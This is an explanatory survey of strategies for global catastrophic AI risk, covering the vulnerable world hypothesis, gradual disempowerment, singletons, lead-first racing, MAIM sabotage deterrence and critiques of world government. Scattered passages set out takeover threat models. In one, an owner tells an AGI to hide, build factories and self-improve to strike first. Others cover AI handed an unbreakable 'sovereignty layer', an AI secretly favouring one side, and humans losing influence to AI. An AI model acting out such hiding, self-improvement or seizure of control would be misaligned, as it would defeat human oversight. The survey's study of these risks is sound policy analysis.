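Type 2a vulnerabilities usually involve states. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because their missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had reason to strike first out of fear. Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence in the same category, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

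Better coordination would not prevent a Type 0 disaster, since Bostrom defines it as one that well-coordinated actors would still cause unknowingly. He illustrates the danger with Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Scientists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, other scientists had correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but a mistake in that calculation could have ended human history.

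Nobody knows whether some future technology will make ruin nearly inevitable under the present world order. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls the view that this is extremely unlikely the "Friendly World Hypothesis", the rough opposite of Bostrom's view. One argument for it is that if destruction were that easy, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of the possibilities arise by chance, while people who understand the science can search deliberately. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands under a thin protective coating. Fire would be unknown there until somebody learned enough chemistry to start one, and it could then burn across the planet. The example shows that such a danger is possible, but not that one exists on Earth. Bostrom also leaves the question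 open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that his hypothesis is false.

### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

A vulnerable world could try to protect itself by restricting technology, changing people's motives, or improving its policing or global governance. Bostrom expects little from restricting technology in general, because a complete halt to invention would itself be an existential catastrophe. Governments could still discourage particular lines of research, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium, and speed up protective ones, such as monitoring for disease outbreaks. This gains time, but it does not solve the problem if attack remains permanently easier than defence.

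Changing people's motives does little against Type 1 vulnerabilities, because so few attackers are needed. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. For example, the number might be between one and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. If 10,000 people are willing to attack, reducing them to 5,000 helps only if the weapon requires more than 5,000 attackers, which has a probability of about 7.5 per cent.

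Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what effective policing might involve. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI looks for signs that someone is preparing an attack, and officers can then intervene. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Such policing could stop lone attackers, but it would not stop a government from launching a first strike. It might even make wars between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people.

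States would therefore also need a reliable way to restrain one another. In the safe first strike example, a global authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check, or it could keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated. Some dangers would require both policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it refused because its constitution protected their privacy. This is a weakest-link problem like eradicating a disease, but with much less room for failure.

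Bostrom doubts that it would work for governments to wait until a black ball comes into view, because states can take decades to negotiate a treaty and a dangerous discovery might leave them only days. During the Cold War, both sides accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A government could build a surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but Bostrom admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would itself be a risk.

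Bostrom says the hypothesis gives a pro tanto reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He accepts that surveillance could protect despots and that a captured world government might end political progress, and he does not judge whether the benefits are greater than these risks. Critics think that central power of this kind would be the larger danger.

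The powers Bostrom has in mind are also narrow. Police would need to stop only acts that nearly everyone condemns, and global institutions would need to settle only disputes that could devastate civilisation. Either a dominant superpower or a multilateral body could do this, so the argument does not by itself show that states must agree as equals. Bostrom would begin with partial measures, such as closer oversight of biology laboratories and background checks on their staff.

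### Obedient AI in many hands

Alignment could itself create a vulnerability if many people owned aligned AI. Seth Herd, who works on alignment, made this argument in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any work a person can, and it runs as follows:

1. The first AGI will obey its owners. People who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of humanity's. An AI that follows instructions is also probably easier to build than one with good values of its own, and its owners can correct mistakes along the way.
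2. The first owners will probably not stop others from building AGI. Unless AI improves very suddenly, they would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then watch the world for new ones. This might fail or start a nuclear war, and the owners may lack the nerve to try.
3. AGI therefore spreads to more owners, and it soon becomes able to improve itself.
4. Whoever attacks first probably wins. An owner could tell an AGI to hide, build automated factories underground or in space, make itself more intelligent and develop weapons until it had one that would work.
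5. Eventually somebody does this. The result could be extinction or a permanent dictatorship, because a vicious owner would strike while better people hoped for peace.

Alignment does not prevent this, because an aligned AI does what its owner asks. Herd calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once, since the target of a successful first strike gets no second chance. In Bostrom's terms, it starts as a Type 2a vulnerability, in which a few powerful owners are tempted to attack, and becomes more like Type 1 as AGI spreads.

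The argument depends most on the fourth step. Herd cites Eli Tyre, who reached a similar conclusion by assuming that future weapons will favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that somebody could develop them cheaply or secretly. If defence were easier or preparations were hard to hide, owners could deter one another. Herd thinks surprise favours the attacker because it is easier to set off an explosion than to prevent one, but this is a judgement about weapons that do not exist yet.

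Two days after publishing the argument, Herd revised his conclusion in response to readers. He now thought the danger would be so obvious that the first owners of AGI would probably try to stop it from spreading, even at some risk. He also thought the world could survive, "but not indefinitely", if only a handful of governments controlled superintelligence, much as it has survived with nine nuclear powers.

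The risk of an attack depends heavily on how many owners there are. In the discussion of a follow-up essay, *Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI*, a reader asked about a world with a hundred obedient AGIs, which governments, companies and rich individuals would own and ordinary people could rent. If each owner had a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking in any year, the chance of at least one attack within 50 years would be 36 per cent with nine owners and over 99 per cent with a hundred. Nine owners would reach about the same figure after 500 years. A lower yearly chance would make the risk accumulate more slowly, but it would keep accumulating unless something changed.

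The follow-up essay names three ways out, which are to put obedient AGI in the hands of a power structure people trust, create an AGI with good values that answers to nobody, or persuade everyone not to build AGI. Herd did not think any of these would be easy. He hoped that the first leaders to talk with a superhuman AI would understand the danger and declare a worldwide moratorium. They would enforce it with their own AI and share the benefits widely so that other governments accepted it. They would then use the time to develop an AI with good values and give it lasting control. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, he later shared a draft of advice to the White House. He expected the US government to recognise AGI's military importance and thought it might work with China to slow the spread of AGI.

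### Losing influence without a war

People might also lose control gradually, without any attack. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. Voters and consumers have some direct control, but governments also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. By the paper's figures, pay for labour had stayed at around 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century.

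If AI did the work more cheaply, much of this dependence would end. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their people. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army might obey. Culture could also come to depend less on people. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it without human followers.

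These changes would reinforce one another. A state might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but its citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. In a mild version, people remain rich but have less and less say in decisions. In a severe version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and people may eventually be unable to survive.

People could avoid an AI takeover when superintelligence arrives and still lose control during the following decades. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions, so aligning individual systems would not be enough. The outcome would resemble a takeover, although no AI system would have to plan it.

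Competition between countries makes this harder to prevent. A government that kept people in charge of its army and economy might fall behind one that handed them over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own and taxing AI revenue. A country that adopted any of these measures would give up some of the gains from AI. If only some countries did so, the most powerful economies could end up being those where people had the least influence. The measures would therefore require international coordination, and even then Kulveit and colleagues expect them to be mostly stopgaps. They think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

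The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out political conflict. The account includes feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. For example, people who lost their jobs or influence could organise, and governments could change course. Jedlička also thinks that the expectation of powerful AI could cause social upheaval before it arrives.

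The objection is strongest for the early stages, while strikes and elections are still effective. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that AI surveillance could eventually stop protests before they began. Also, if resistance succeeded in one country, its government would have to compete with countries where resistance had failed.

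### A future that nobody chose

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* makes a broader argument about what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming may be an example. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land. Their larger populations tended to win fights over territory, so other groups had to migrate, die or take up farming themselves.

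Digital minds could change in a similar way. If the most productive ones made the most copies of themselves, later generations might lose every trait that did not help them compete, perhaps including consciousness. In space, settlers who used all their resources to expand could eventually outnumber those who used some for other purposes.

Modern life seems to offer evidence against this, because countries keep many rules that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. But people today have far more than they need to survive, and technology changes too quickly for the most competitive practices to spread everywhere. Growth and technological change may both slow eventually, which would give competition more time to work.

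Assadi names three conditions that could let humanity choose its future: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a defensive advantage strong enough to let communities ignore their competitors. If each had a 40 per cent chance of arising when the ones before it did not, the chance that none arose would be 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. To bring that below 5 per cent, each condition would need a chance of more than 63 per cent. Anyone who thinks an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three must, to be consistent, consider that future at least as likely as none of them arising.

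A strong defensive advantage would remove this particular reason for coordination. Assadi also leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad and warns that attempts to prevent one might fail or create other dangers.

### A singleton need not be a world state

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the term "singleton", which is broader than "world government", for an order that could solve these problems. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

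A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship, but it could also take other forms. All advanced societies might come to share the same basic values and so act as one. They might instead adopt a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another, which would give outsiders a selfish reason to join. A superintelligence might also enforce a few background rules to guarantee security and leave everything else to people, who would hardly notice it. A singleton could therefore contain many communities with different aims. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

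A singleton of any form could stop arms races, prevent a wasteful rush to colonise space and redirect the competitive pressures that Assadi describes. In 2005 Bostrom thought that one was more likely than not to form eventually. He also warned that a bad singleton would be worse than a bad state, because no neighbour could overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better way to live. It might also last for ever if its surveillance were good enough.

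An ordinary treaty between great powers is not a singleton, because its parties can leave. It would come closer to one if they handed enforcement to something none of them could overrule.

### What Plan A proposes after its pause

Plan A ends with an arrangement of this kind. The preparations begin in the 2030s, while the United States and China still keep AI at or below the level of top human experts. Astral Codex Ten explains that uneven growth could otherwise restart the arms race. If two equal economies grew by 150 and 100 per cent a year, the faster one would be about nine times as large after ten years. Somebody could also turn the technology for curing cancer into a biological weapon. Governments would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that they would all monitor.

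Most people would no longer need to work. In the summary by 80,000 Hours, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s. Citizens receive a dividend tied to the amount of compute, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. This would end poverty, but it resembles the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which people live on payments from a state that no longer needs their labour. Plan A is meant to preserve people's influence by spreading AI widely and giving voters trustworthy AI forecasts of each policy's effects.

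Around 2040, once researchers are very certain that they have aligned AI, governments would give it control of what Scott Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". AI would then refuse to cooperate with a coup or an unjustified nuclear launch. Human leaders would keep the "policy layer", which covers everyday decisions. Each country could choose its AI's values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and the AI systems would bargain to settle conflicts. People may eventually break a treaty, so the purpose is to replace it with a safeguard they cannot break.

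That strength is also the handover's main danger, because people might be unable to reverse it. Each government would have to believe that the AI in control of its missiles did not secretly favour its rival. If researchers were wrong about alignment, governments would themselves have caused an AI takeover. The veto would also work only against sudden acts. It could stop a nuclear launch but not a gradual loss of human influence, which involves no single decision for an AI to refuse.

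In the story, AI systems begin to build superintelligence soon after the handover, but Alexander would let them take until 2100 if they needed that long to make sure it was safe. Waiting would be much less dangerous once AI could prevent a nuclear war.

Superintelligence would then help governments plan the settlement of space. The plan's proposals include auctions for galaxies and limits on torture and slavery. Without such limits, a distant colony could treat its inhabitants however it liked. The proposals leave the exact definitions partly to superintelligence because nobody can yet say precisely, for example, which experiences are bad for those who have them. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant defending the plan thought AI might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all of these problems.

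## The view that a leading coalition or deterrence must restrain rivals

Some strategists doubt that rivals will agree to limits on AI in time, or keep to them, and would rely mainly on power to restrain them. One group wants the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence first and then offer other countries terms. Another wants each great power to threaten any rival that tries to reach it alone. Both expect agreements to follow, but only once rivals have strong reasons to sign.

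### Leading first and setting terms afterwards

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the free world must stay ahead of its rivals in AI. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* assumes that superintelligence will be militarily decisive. Aschenbrenner compares the advantage it would give to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had roughly as many troops and tanks as the coalition, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people in the conflict, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks the leader could even disable a rival's nuclear weapons before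 they were fired.

A lead would also give developers time to work on safety. During a period of very rapid progress, they might need to pause for six months to make sure they could control their systems. That would use up a quarter of a two-year lead. With a lead of only two months, the same pause would put the United States four months behind, so Aschenbrenner expects that a government in a close race would not pause.

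He considers a treaty at this stage fanciful. Leaders who took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see how much they could gain by winning. The arms control agreements of the 1980s were stable, in his view, because each superpower kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by secretly building more. A world with no nuclear weapons would be less stable, since the first country to rearm could dominate the rest. He thinks limits on superintelligence would have the same weakness, because a few months of secret work might decide the outcome.

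Aschenbrenner would offer China and other adversaries a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would give them a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He models the deal on nuclear non-proliferation, in which countries that gave up the bomb received help with civilian nuclear power, and American military strength backed the rules. The deal would also address risks that remain after alignment. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence will help people invent cheap new means of mass killing, which could reach terrorists or states such as North Korea.

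Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a related strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, quickly expand its capacity, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from authoritarian rivals. According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, the coalition would also offer autocracies the benefits of AI to persuade them to stop competing.

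Amodei has since put more weight on restraint within the coalition. The news site The Decoder reports that the central demand of his later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. By 2026 he also favoured slower development.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, Philipp Dubach finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner had expected governments to tighten security around AI, but the United States loosened its export controls and companies made commercial deals abroad. This is a serious problem for his strategy because he had warned that China could outbuild the United States in electricity and steal its methods, which would leave little time for safety.

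### The first project as a world government

Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its paper *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that if the first project to build AGI gained a very large lead, it might become the government of the world without anyone having planned it.

The argument starts from the premise that somebody has to decide what values and rules an AGI should follow, and what it should do when those rules are unclear. The obvious candidate is the board that runs the project. If the AGI then helped to build superintelligence quickly, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival system. The project would then be what Bostrom calls a singleton, and its board would decide what happened next, including whether to give any power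 back.

A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government can monitor it and take it over. A government project would have more freedom, although other countries might threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment to get access to the AI. A multilateral project would face the least opposition, because its members might control the entire chip supply chain and fewer powerful countries would be outside it.

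Forethought still thinks the possibility of world government counts in favour of a multilateral project, because the other members could oppose any government that became authoritarian. However, sharing control makes it easier for the project to dominate everyone outside it, even as it makes a dictatorship less likely.

Forethought would limit formal power to a coalition of democracies, partly because the United States might refuse to join a project that gave every country a say, and go ahead alone. Another reason is that citizens' attitudes differ. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the army, against 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the coalition. Forethought also argues that the largest gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding rule by one person. Going from one person to 100 million multiplies the number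 represented by 100 million, while going from several hundred million to all 8 billion multiplies it by only ten or so. This argument depends on measuring the gain as a multiple. The second step adds far more people than the first, and those left out would have good reason to object.

Countries in the coalition would have fixed votes, weighted by size. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If every person had one vote, a country could take control by expanding its population, perhaps with digital citizens. For example, a country that started with a tenth of the coalition's people and doubled its population every year would have 64 per cent after four years if the other countries stayed the same size. Fixed weights would prevent this takeover by keeping the country's share of the votes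 at a tenth, but the votes would become less and less representative of the population.

The arrangement would therefore be temporary. Members would agree to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the countries in the satellite organisation Intelsat did, and could use advanced AI to help design a better one. The proposal's weakness is that a project powerful enough to govern the world might also be able to ignore the deadline.

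Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances that the coalition would respect their sovereignty. Otherwise they might try to steal the AI, neglect safety to catch up, or attack.

Forethought calls these implications "weakly held" and published the note as unfinished work that it did not plan to continue. Forethought claims only that the possibility of world government makes these features more desirable, and leaves open whether they are best overall. That possibility depends on progress being fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one project, since no single board would be in charge if competitors soon caught up.

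### Why a bid for dominance might provoke an attack

A rival that believed Aschenbrenner's argument would expect to lose its independence, and might attack to prevent this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) base this objection on the assumptions behind the race itself, that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. Nuclear-armed states are secure because they can retaliate. If an American project threatened to take that ability away, China or Russia might consider a limited attack less dangerous than letting the project finish. Amodei gave them reason to worry when he wrote in his essay of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

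Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States might race without a serious risk of war, and reject them all:

- **Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do.** In that case they are not racing, and the United States has no need to hurry.
- **It hides its progress.** This is unlikely to work, because the project would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many staff.
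- **China holds back because it expects to win.** The race would then be close, and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

Security strong enough to stop China from stealing American research would protect the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

The answer to the first possibility is less convincing than the others. A government may race because it expects its rivals to recognize the importance of advanced AI later than it does, as Aschenbrenner predicted China would. It could then build a lead while the risk of attack was low. The risk would be greatest near the end of the race, when everyone could see who was winning, which is when Aschenbrenner would offer his deal.

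China would also need to believe that the United States would keep its promises once nobody could force it to. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, finds it hard to imagine a promise that would bind a country with so much power. He mentions the possibility of training the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. The United States may not want to accept this constraint. If it did, other countries would still need a way to check that the AI had the rule. The lead-first strategy therefore needs verification even if the leader wins, and so do the assurances that Forethought recommends.

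*The Manhattan Trap* describes two dangers of a race besides war. The first is that developers could lose control of AI. A decisive lead is most likely if AI improves extremely fast, which would also give developers the least time to learn how to control it. The second is that the few people in charge of the winning system could use it against their own country and end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

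A rational government might race anyway. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome just as bad. Building is then the safer choice. But if building also carried more than about an 11 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war, the combined risk would exceed 20 per cent and the United States would do better to hold back. The same would be true if an agreement reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

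Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so verification could be far from perfect. That threshold is low because racing alone gains a state so little. If the payoff for racing alone were 9 instead of 2, a state should hold back only if it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. Above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

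Governments may be less willing to attack than the argument suggests. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that an attack might fail. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. However, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think either country might take a similar risk if the other's AI were clearly and rapidly improving itself. A race would also make a war over Taiwan more likely, because so many of the world's advanced chips come from there.

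Rendall and his co-authors also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If he is right, rivals have less reason to attack the leader, but the leader also has less to gain from winning the race. Advocates of racing cannot easily use his argument to dismiss the danger of war, because it also weakens their case for racing.

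Some critics think the strategy could create the race it is meant to win. According to *Against Aschenbrenner*, describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous world in his essay more likely. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner would answer that China will compete once it understands the stakes, and that the United States cannot safely wait to see whether it does.

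### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let that rival dominate them. They want to use the threat of such attacks to prevent a race, because governments that expect sabotage have little reason to bid for dominance. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

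The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would instead act before its rival's AI project succeeded, because afterwards it might be too late. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a game-theoretic model in which a state that has lost the race has no credible way to strike back.

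The clearest example of what MAIM would deter is fully automated AI research, in which many AI systems develop their own successors with little human supervision. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) consider this the most plausible route to dominance and also a plausible way to lose control of AI. Even the leader's allies would therefore have reason to object to such research.

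Deterrence of this kind requires progress rivals can see, red lines they understand, the means to carry out the threat, and a way to keep a confrontation from growing into a war. Critics have found problems with all four.

#### Seeing a rival's progress

AI is harder to count than missiles, and even developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this is circular. A state needs a credible threat to get inspections, but without inspections it cannot tell when a rival has crossed the line, so its threat to respond is not credible. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be closer to blackmail.

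Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already have strong reasons to spy on foreign AI projects, and that security at most AI companies is poor. They also say that most projections give automated research months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. MIRI notes that others think it could happen too fast for a response. If it took only days or weeks, a red line at automated research would be too late, however good the intelligence was.

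#### Drawing a red line

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is easy to recognise. AI, by contrast, takes over research gradually, and a developer could advance in steps that each seem too small to justify sabotage. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over red lines for automated research. Some also described a difficulty with precise red lines. A score on a particular test, for example, is easy to check but may be a poor measure of the danger that governments care about.

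Hendrycks and Khoja do not think deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. They have not defined the threshold, and no rival has tested it. Governments could begin with a vague warning about AI and clarify it in regular talks. But the comparison is limited, because few countries have any reason to come close to crippling the American power grid, while AI companies move towards automated research in the ordinary course of business.

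#### Carrying out the threat

MIRI expects sabotage to slow a project but not stop it, because developers can repair the damage and spread their work over many sites. In two tabletop exercises it describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides still made progress, but more slowly. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by an analyst at the research organisation RAND, argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

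Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can be useful even if it only slows a determined rival. Protecting a project against sabotage takes money and time. A government that protected its project while refusing inspections would also reveal its intentions, and the other side could then justify a stronger response. But a government that expected to dominate the world permanently might accept a long delay and heavy damage.

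#### Keeping a confrontation under control

Under MAIM, states would begin with limited interference and go further only if the rival persisted. Each step would show the rival how serious they were and give it a chance to stop. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became highly resistant to sabotage, only the threat of open military attack would remain.

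Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame deterrence for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. This is a good answer if governments would attack one another's projects anyway, because clear warnings would then make mistakes less likely. But if governments would otherwise leave those projects alone, encouraging them to prepare for sabotage adds a danger.

Delaney therefore separates the prediction that states will behave in this way from the recommendation that they should. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power to a United States with sole control of superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates give deterrence about a 25 per cent chance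 of working as intended. They also imply a 17 per cent chance that China would act and the United States would not back down, which could mean war or a race that continued under attack.

### The agreements that both strategies need

Leading a coalition and relying on deterrence require opposite policies at home. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to secure its AI laboratories against theft. Deterrence, however, works better if rivals can monitor a project and disable it. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should build data centres far from cities and military bases, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and avoid the strongest cybersecurity. A government that followed Aschenbrenner's advice would appear to its rivals to be preparing a breakout.

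In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, 2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the AI race or limit its pace. If these measures made a rival's lead survivable, governments would have less reason to race or to attack.

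Hendrycks and Khoja say a minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaty, but the more stable forms need a good deal of coordination, including inspections, talks about red lines, and restraint in protecting projects against sabotage. They expect deterrence to lead to these measures, because governments will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason. Delaney thinks whether the standoff lasts depends crucially on verification, since a government that suspects a secret project will be tempted to start its own.

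MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Rivals could detect a violation more easily and would have longer to respond, but some of the benefits of advanced AI would arrive later. This regime would resemble the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which also limits compute and allows members to disrupt projects outside it. The main difference is that governments would accept the limits because of a threat, which would be credible only if each could see that the other was complying.

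## The view that many centres of power are safer than a global regime

Opponents of a global regime think it could become more dangerous than the risks it was meant to prevent. They would rather keep many independent governments, companies and communities, so that one bad decision cannot ruin everyone. Most still accept some cooperation between countries.

### Why a world tyranny might last

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known version of the argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks. The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century, including those of Russia, Germany and China, tried to change human behaviour radically, and over 100 million civilians died at their hands. But the worst of these regimes did not last long. Hitler ruled for less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after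 Stalin died. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. He reasons as follows:

1. Past totalitarian regimes ended or softened because foreign armies defeated them or because new leaders relaxed them after a dictator's death.
2. New leaders did this largely because they could see that freer countries were doing better. A regime could hide the outside world from its future leaders, but it would then fall behind its rivals.
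3. A world government would have no rivals. It could not lose a foreign war, and it could isolate its future leaders without falling behind anyone.
4. Technology could make it more stable still. Better surveillance would expose dissent, and longer lives for rulers would postpone the problem of succession.
5. A totalitarian world government could therefore last much longer than any earlier tyranny.

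Caplan also thinks fear of catastrophe could give governments a reason to unite. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he sees fascism and communism as movements that demanded great sacrifices, and total control, to overcome a grave danger. Warnings about engineered pandemics might have the same effect.

On his Econlib blog (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. In the chapter he lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if only one country remains. He admits these are guesses, but they show how much of his concern is about political unification.

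80,000 Hours puts the chance of perpetual totalitarianism well below 5 per cent, but Caplan's 5 per cent estimate was for a regime that lasted a thousand years. To last for ever, a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. In the online discussion *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, an evolutionary psychologist doubted that any regime could survive thousands of generations of change in rulers and subjects. Someone replied that rulers might use genetic engineering to make people docile, or cure ageing and never hand over power. AI might also enforce a regime's values indefinitely. Even a tyranny that eventually fell could be an existential catastrophe, if it had already destroyed most of humanity's prospects.

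A larger gap in the argument is that it explains why a totalitarian world government would last, but not why a world government would become totalitarian. A world federation might have elections and independent courts. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government*, gives some reasons to doubt that these would be enough. Like Bostrom, he points out that nobody could emigrate from a world state. Voters also know little about their national governments, and Somin expects this problem to be worse with a global one. Both points suggest that people would find it hard to correct a bad world government, but they don't show that a world government would probably become a dictatorship.

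James Hughes complained in IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* that such critics count what governments have visibly done and overlook the harm people suffer without government. He claimed that even Stalin's worst excesses affected the average Soviet citizen less than the lack of a government affected the average Somali. The comparison is not very close, because people without a world government still have about 200 national ones. It fits relations between states better, since no authority stands above them to prevent a nuclear war.

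### Hanson's and Tabarrok's replies to Bostrom

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some future technology will devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance become much stronger. The economist Robin Hanson soon objected, in a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that Bostrom had looked for new advantages of stronger governance while saying almost nothing about its disadvantages. Bostrom had left them out because he thought they were already well known, but Hanson thinks there are more to find.

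One of Hanson's own suggestions is that a world government might decay. *Will World Government Rot?* points out that old software and legal systems become harder to change as their parts come to depend on one another, and that older firms tend to grow more slowly. Industries with many competing firms keep improving because new firms can do what old ones cannot. If a world government decayed, no competitor would be ready to replace it. Hanson offers this as a possibility to study and does not claim to know that it would happen.

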